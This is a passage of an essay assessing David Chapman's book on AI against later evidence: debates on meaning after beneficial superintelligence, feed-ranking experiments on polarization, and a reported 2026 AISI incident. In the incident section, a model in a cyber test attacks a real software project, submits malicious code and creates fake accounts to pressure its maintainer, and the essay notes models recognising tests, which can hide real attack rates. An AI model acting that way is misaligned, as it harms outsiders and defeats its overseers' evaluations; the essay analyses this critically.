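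The future can serve as one of these other places. Some people worry that if AI satisfied every desire, there would be nothing left to look forward to, and humans would become listless consumers like those in the film *WALL-E*. Chapman replies that this kind of hope was always a way of avoiding the present. He suggests that if superintelligence made it impossible, that might be good on balance, because it never worked.

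This argument overlooks that people who use the future as an escape also find meaning in activities directed at it, such as raising a child or training for a race. These would be strange things to do for someone who didn't care how they turned out. Chapman himself recommends imagining good futures to make one more likely. He presumably means to reject only the habit of treating the present as worthless until something better arrives. If so, the worry about *WALL-E* still stands, because it concerns people who have nothing to do now.

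Chapman better answers the fear that people will lose meaning when AI does everything better than they can by pointing out that meanings fade and new ones replace them all the time. An affair that once seemed momentous may come to matter very little, and most of the cultural quarrels of a few years ago are forgotten. He doubts that much meaning would disappear after a eucatastrophe, and thinks life might become far more meaningful.

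Chapman claims that work is meaningful only for a minority. He says many more people find their jobs tedious, though they may enjoy the company of their coworkers. He proposes that if people didn't need to work, they could have the company without the tedium, in something like a greatly improved version of village life. He acknowledges the objection that village life seems constricted and repetitive.

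The claim about a minority is doubtful. In a 2015 YouGov poll, 50 per cent of British workers said their job made a meaningful contribution to the world and 37 per cent said it did not. A job can contribute to the world and still bore the person doing it, so the poll is not conclusive, but it suggests that the loss would affect more people than Chapman allows.

Much of the essay is consistent with *Better Without AI*. The last part of the book already discussed what sort of future people would like, and Chapman links to it in the essay. He had also written in 2023 that transformative AI could be extremely good or extremely bad. His uncertainty is clearer now. In October 2024 he still thought that progress would probably be bad, but two years later he says he has no idea which outcome to expect. He may still lean towards pessimism, but he doesn't say so in this essay.

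Chapman's attitude to incomprehensibility has changed more. In the book, the typical disaster is a world that people cannot make sense of and so cannot act in. In the essay, the whole world may become incomprehensible and people may still live happily in their villages. These views are compatible only if the villagers no longer need to run anything. Someone or something else would then make the important decisions, so AI would hold exactly the power that Chapman tells people to fear in the book. A eucatastrophe is by definition a case in which this goes well, so he can assume that it does for the sake of the question. But the essay does not include the specific path to a good outcome that he demanded in 2023 before he would agree to keep AI running.

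Admitting ignorance also weakens the case for shutting AI down, at least a little. Let *p* be the chance of doom and *D* its harm, and *q* the chance of a eucatastrophe and *B* its benefit. If we ignore the third outcome, in which superintelligence never arrives, shutting down is better when *pD* is larger than *qB*. Nobody can make that comparison if nobody knows *p* or *q*. Chapman could still argue that extinction is permanent while a postponed benefit may come later. That seems to be the best argument for caution under such uncertainty, though it would not satisfy people who expect to die of a disease while they wait.

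### Feed experiments and Mooglebook

The Mooglebook argument is easier to test, because researchers can change what people see on social media and measure what happens. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed them more emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. They also did not prefer the political posts it chose. This is good evidence for the first step of Chapman's argument, that software which maximises engagement will spread hostility without anyone intending it.

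The most direct evidence for the next step comes from Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and moved them down the feed for some participants and up for others. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made them about two points warmer, and seeing more made them colder by about as much, with no detectable difference between Republicans and Democrats.

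Two points is a small effect on one person, although the researchers compare it to about three years of change in the United States as a whole. The effect must level off or fade, because another two points every ten days would add up to 73 points in a year, and nothing like that has happened to people who have used these feeds for a decade. This gives some support to the MetaFilter commenter who thought Chapman underestimates how adaptable people are.

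A longer experiment supports Chapman less on hostility but more on belief. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on hostility between parties. But users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards conservative positions on several questions, and became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Moving in the other direction produced no comparable shift.

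According to the researchers, this asymmetry arose because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This matters for Chapman's proposed remedy, because turning off a recommender system may do little for people it has already influenced. It also means that earlier experiments of this kind show less than they seem to. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) put tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users on chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election and found no significant change in polarization, but those users had already spent years with the algorithm.

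These experiments make it more plausible than when Chapman wrote that Mooglebook causes hostility and changes opinions. They are far from showing that it makes institutions collapse. No experiment on individual users could show that, because each participant still lives among people whose feeds have not changed, and politicians and journalists write for the algorithm either way. The total effect could be much larger than the experiments suggest, or much smaller if other influences counteract it. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to reduce the hostility without the platform's help, which complicates the book's advice to avoid machine learning and is close to the personal filter Jim Rutt hoped for.

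### An autonomous agent misbehaves

The book's other testable claim is that mind-like autonomous AI is the wrong main worry. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a cybersecurity test that July. An Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, went beyond the test and acted against a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports that no harm resulted. Internet access was on during the test and the model's cyber safeguards were off, so the incident does not show how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

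On one reading, this counts heavily against Chapman. An AI system took a series of steps towards completing a task and deceived a person who stood in the way, though nobody had told it to attack an outsider. People who worry about autonomous agents have been describing this kind of behaviour for years. Chapman treated their scenario as a distraction from systems already in use, but by 2026 those systems included autonomous agents. His advice to secure computers would have only partly helped, because fake accounts exploit a volunteer's trust rather than a software flaw.

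The other reading relies on the institute's replays of the scenario, in which telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the same model often said that attacking would be harmful. This would look like hypocrisy or weakness of will in a human, but a language model may have no single self responsible for both the statement and the attacks, and what it says about right and wrong may have little connection to what it does in the middle of a task. This is very close to Chapman's warning about agent-like harms that arise in inhuman ways, and to his complaint that people confuse motives with morals. The danger also depended on the model's power, specifically its internet access and ability to create accounts, and removing either would have prevented much of it.

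The second reading better explains why the model behaved as it did, but the first is more useful for knowing what to watch for. Chapman was right that an AI can be dangerous without a human-like mind. He was wrong to conclude that worries about autonomous agents were mostly misplaced, because an AI can be an agent even if its agency is unlike a human's, and someone who had prepared only for recommender systems would have missed this.

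The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often produced text saying that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose a model attacks in 20 per cent of the cases it does not identify as tests, and never in those it does. If it identifies half of the tests, the measured rate is 10 per cent. If a later version identifies 80 per cent, the measured rate falls to 4 per cent, although the model is just as dangerous outside the laboratory. Chapman's demand for an understanding of how a finished system gets its answers is most persuasive here, because counting attacks cannot distinguish a safer model from one that is better at identifying tests.
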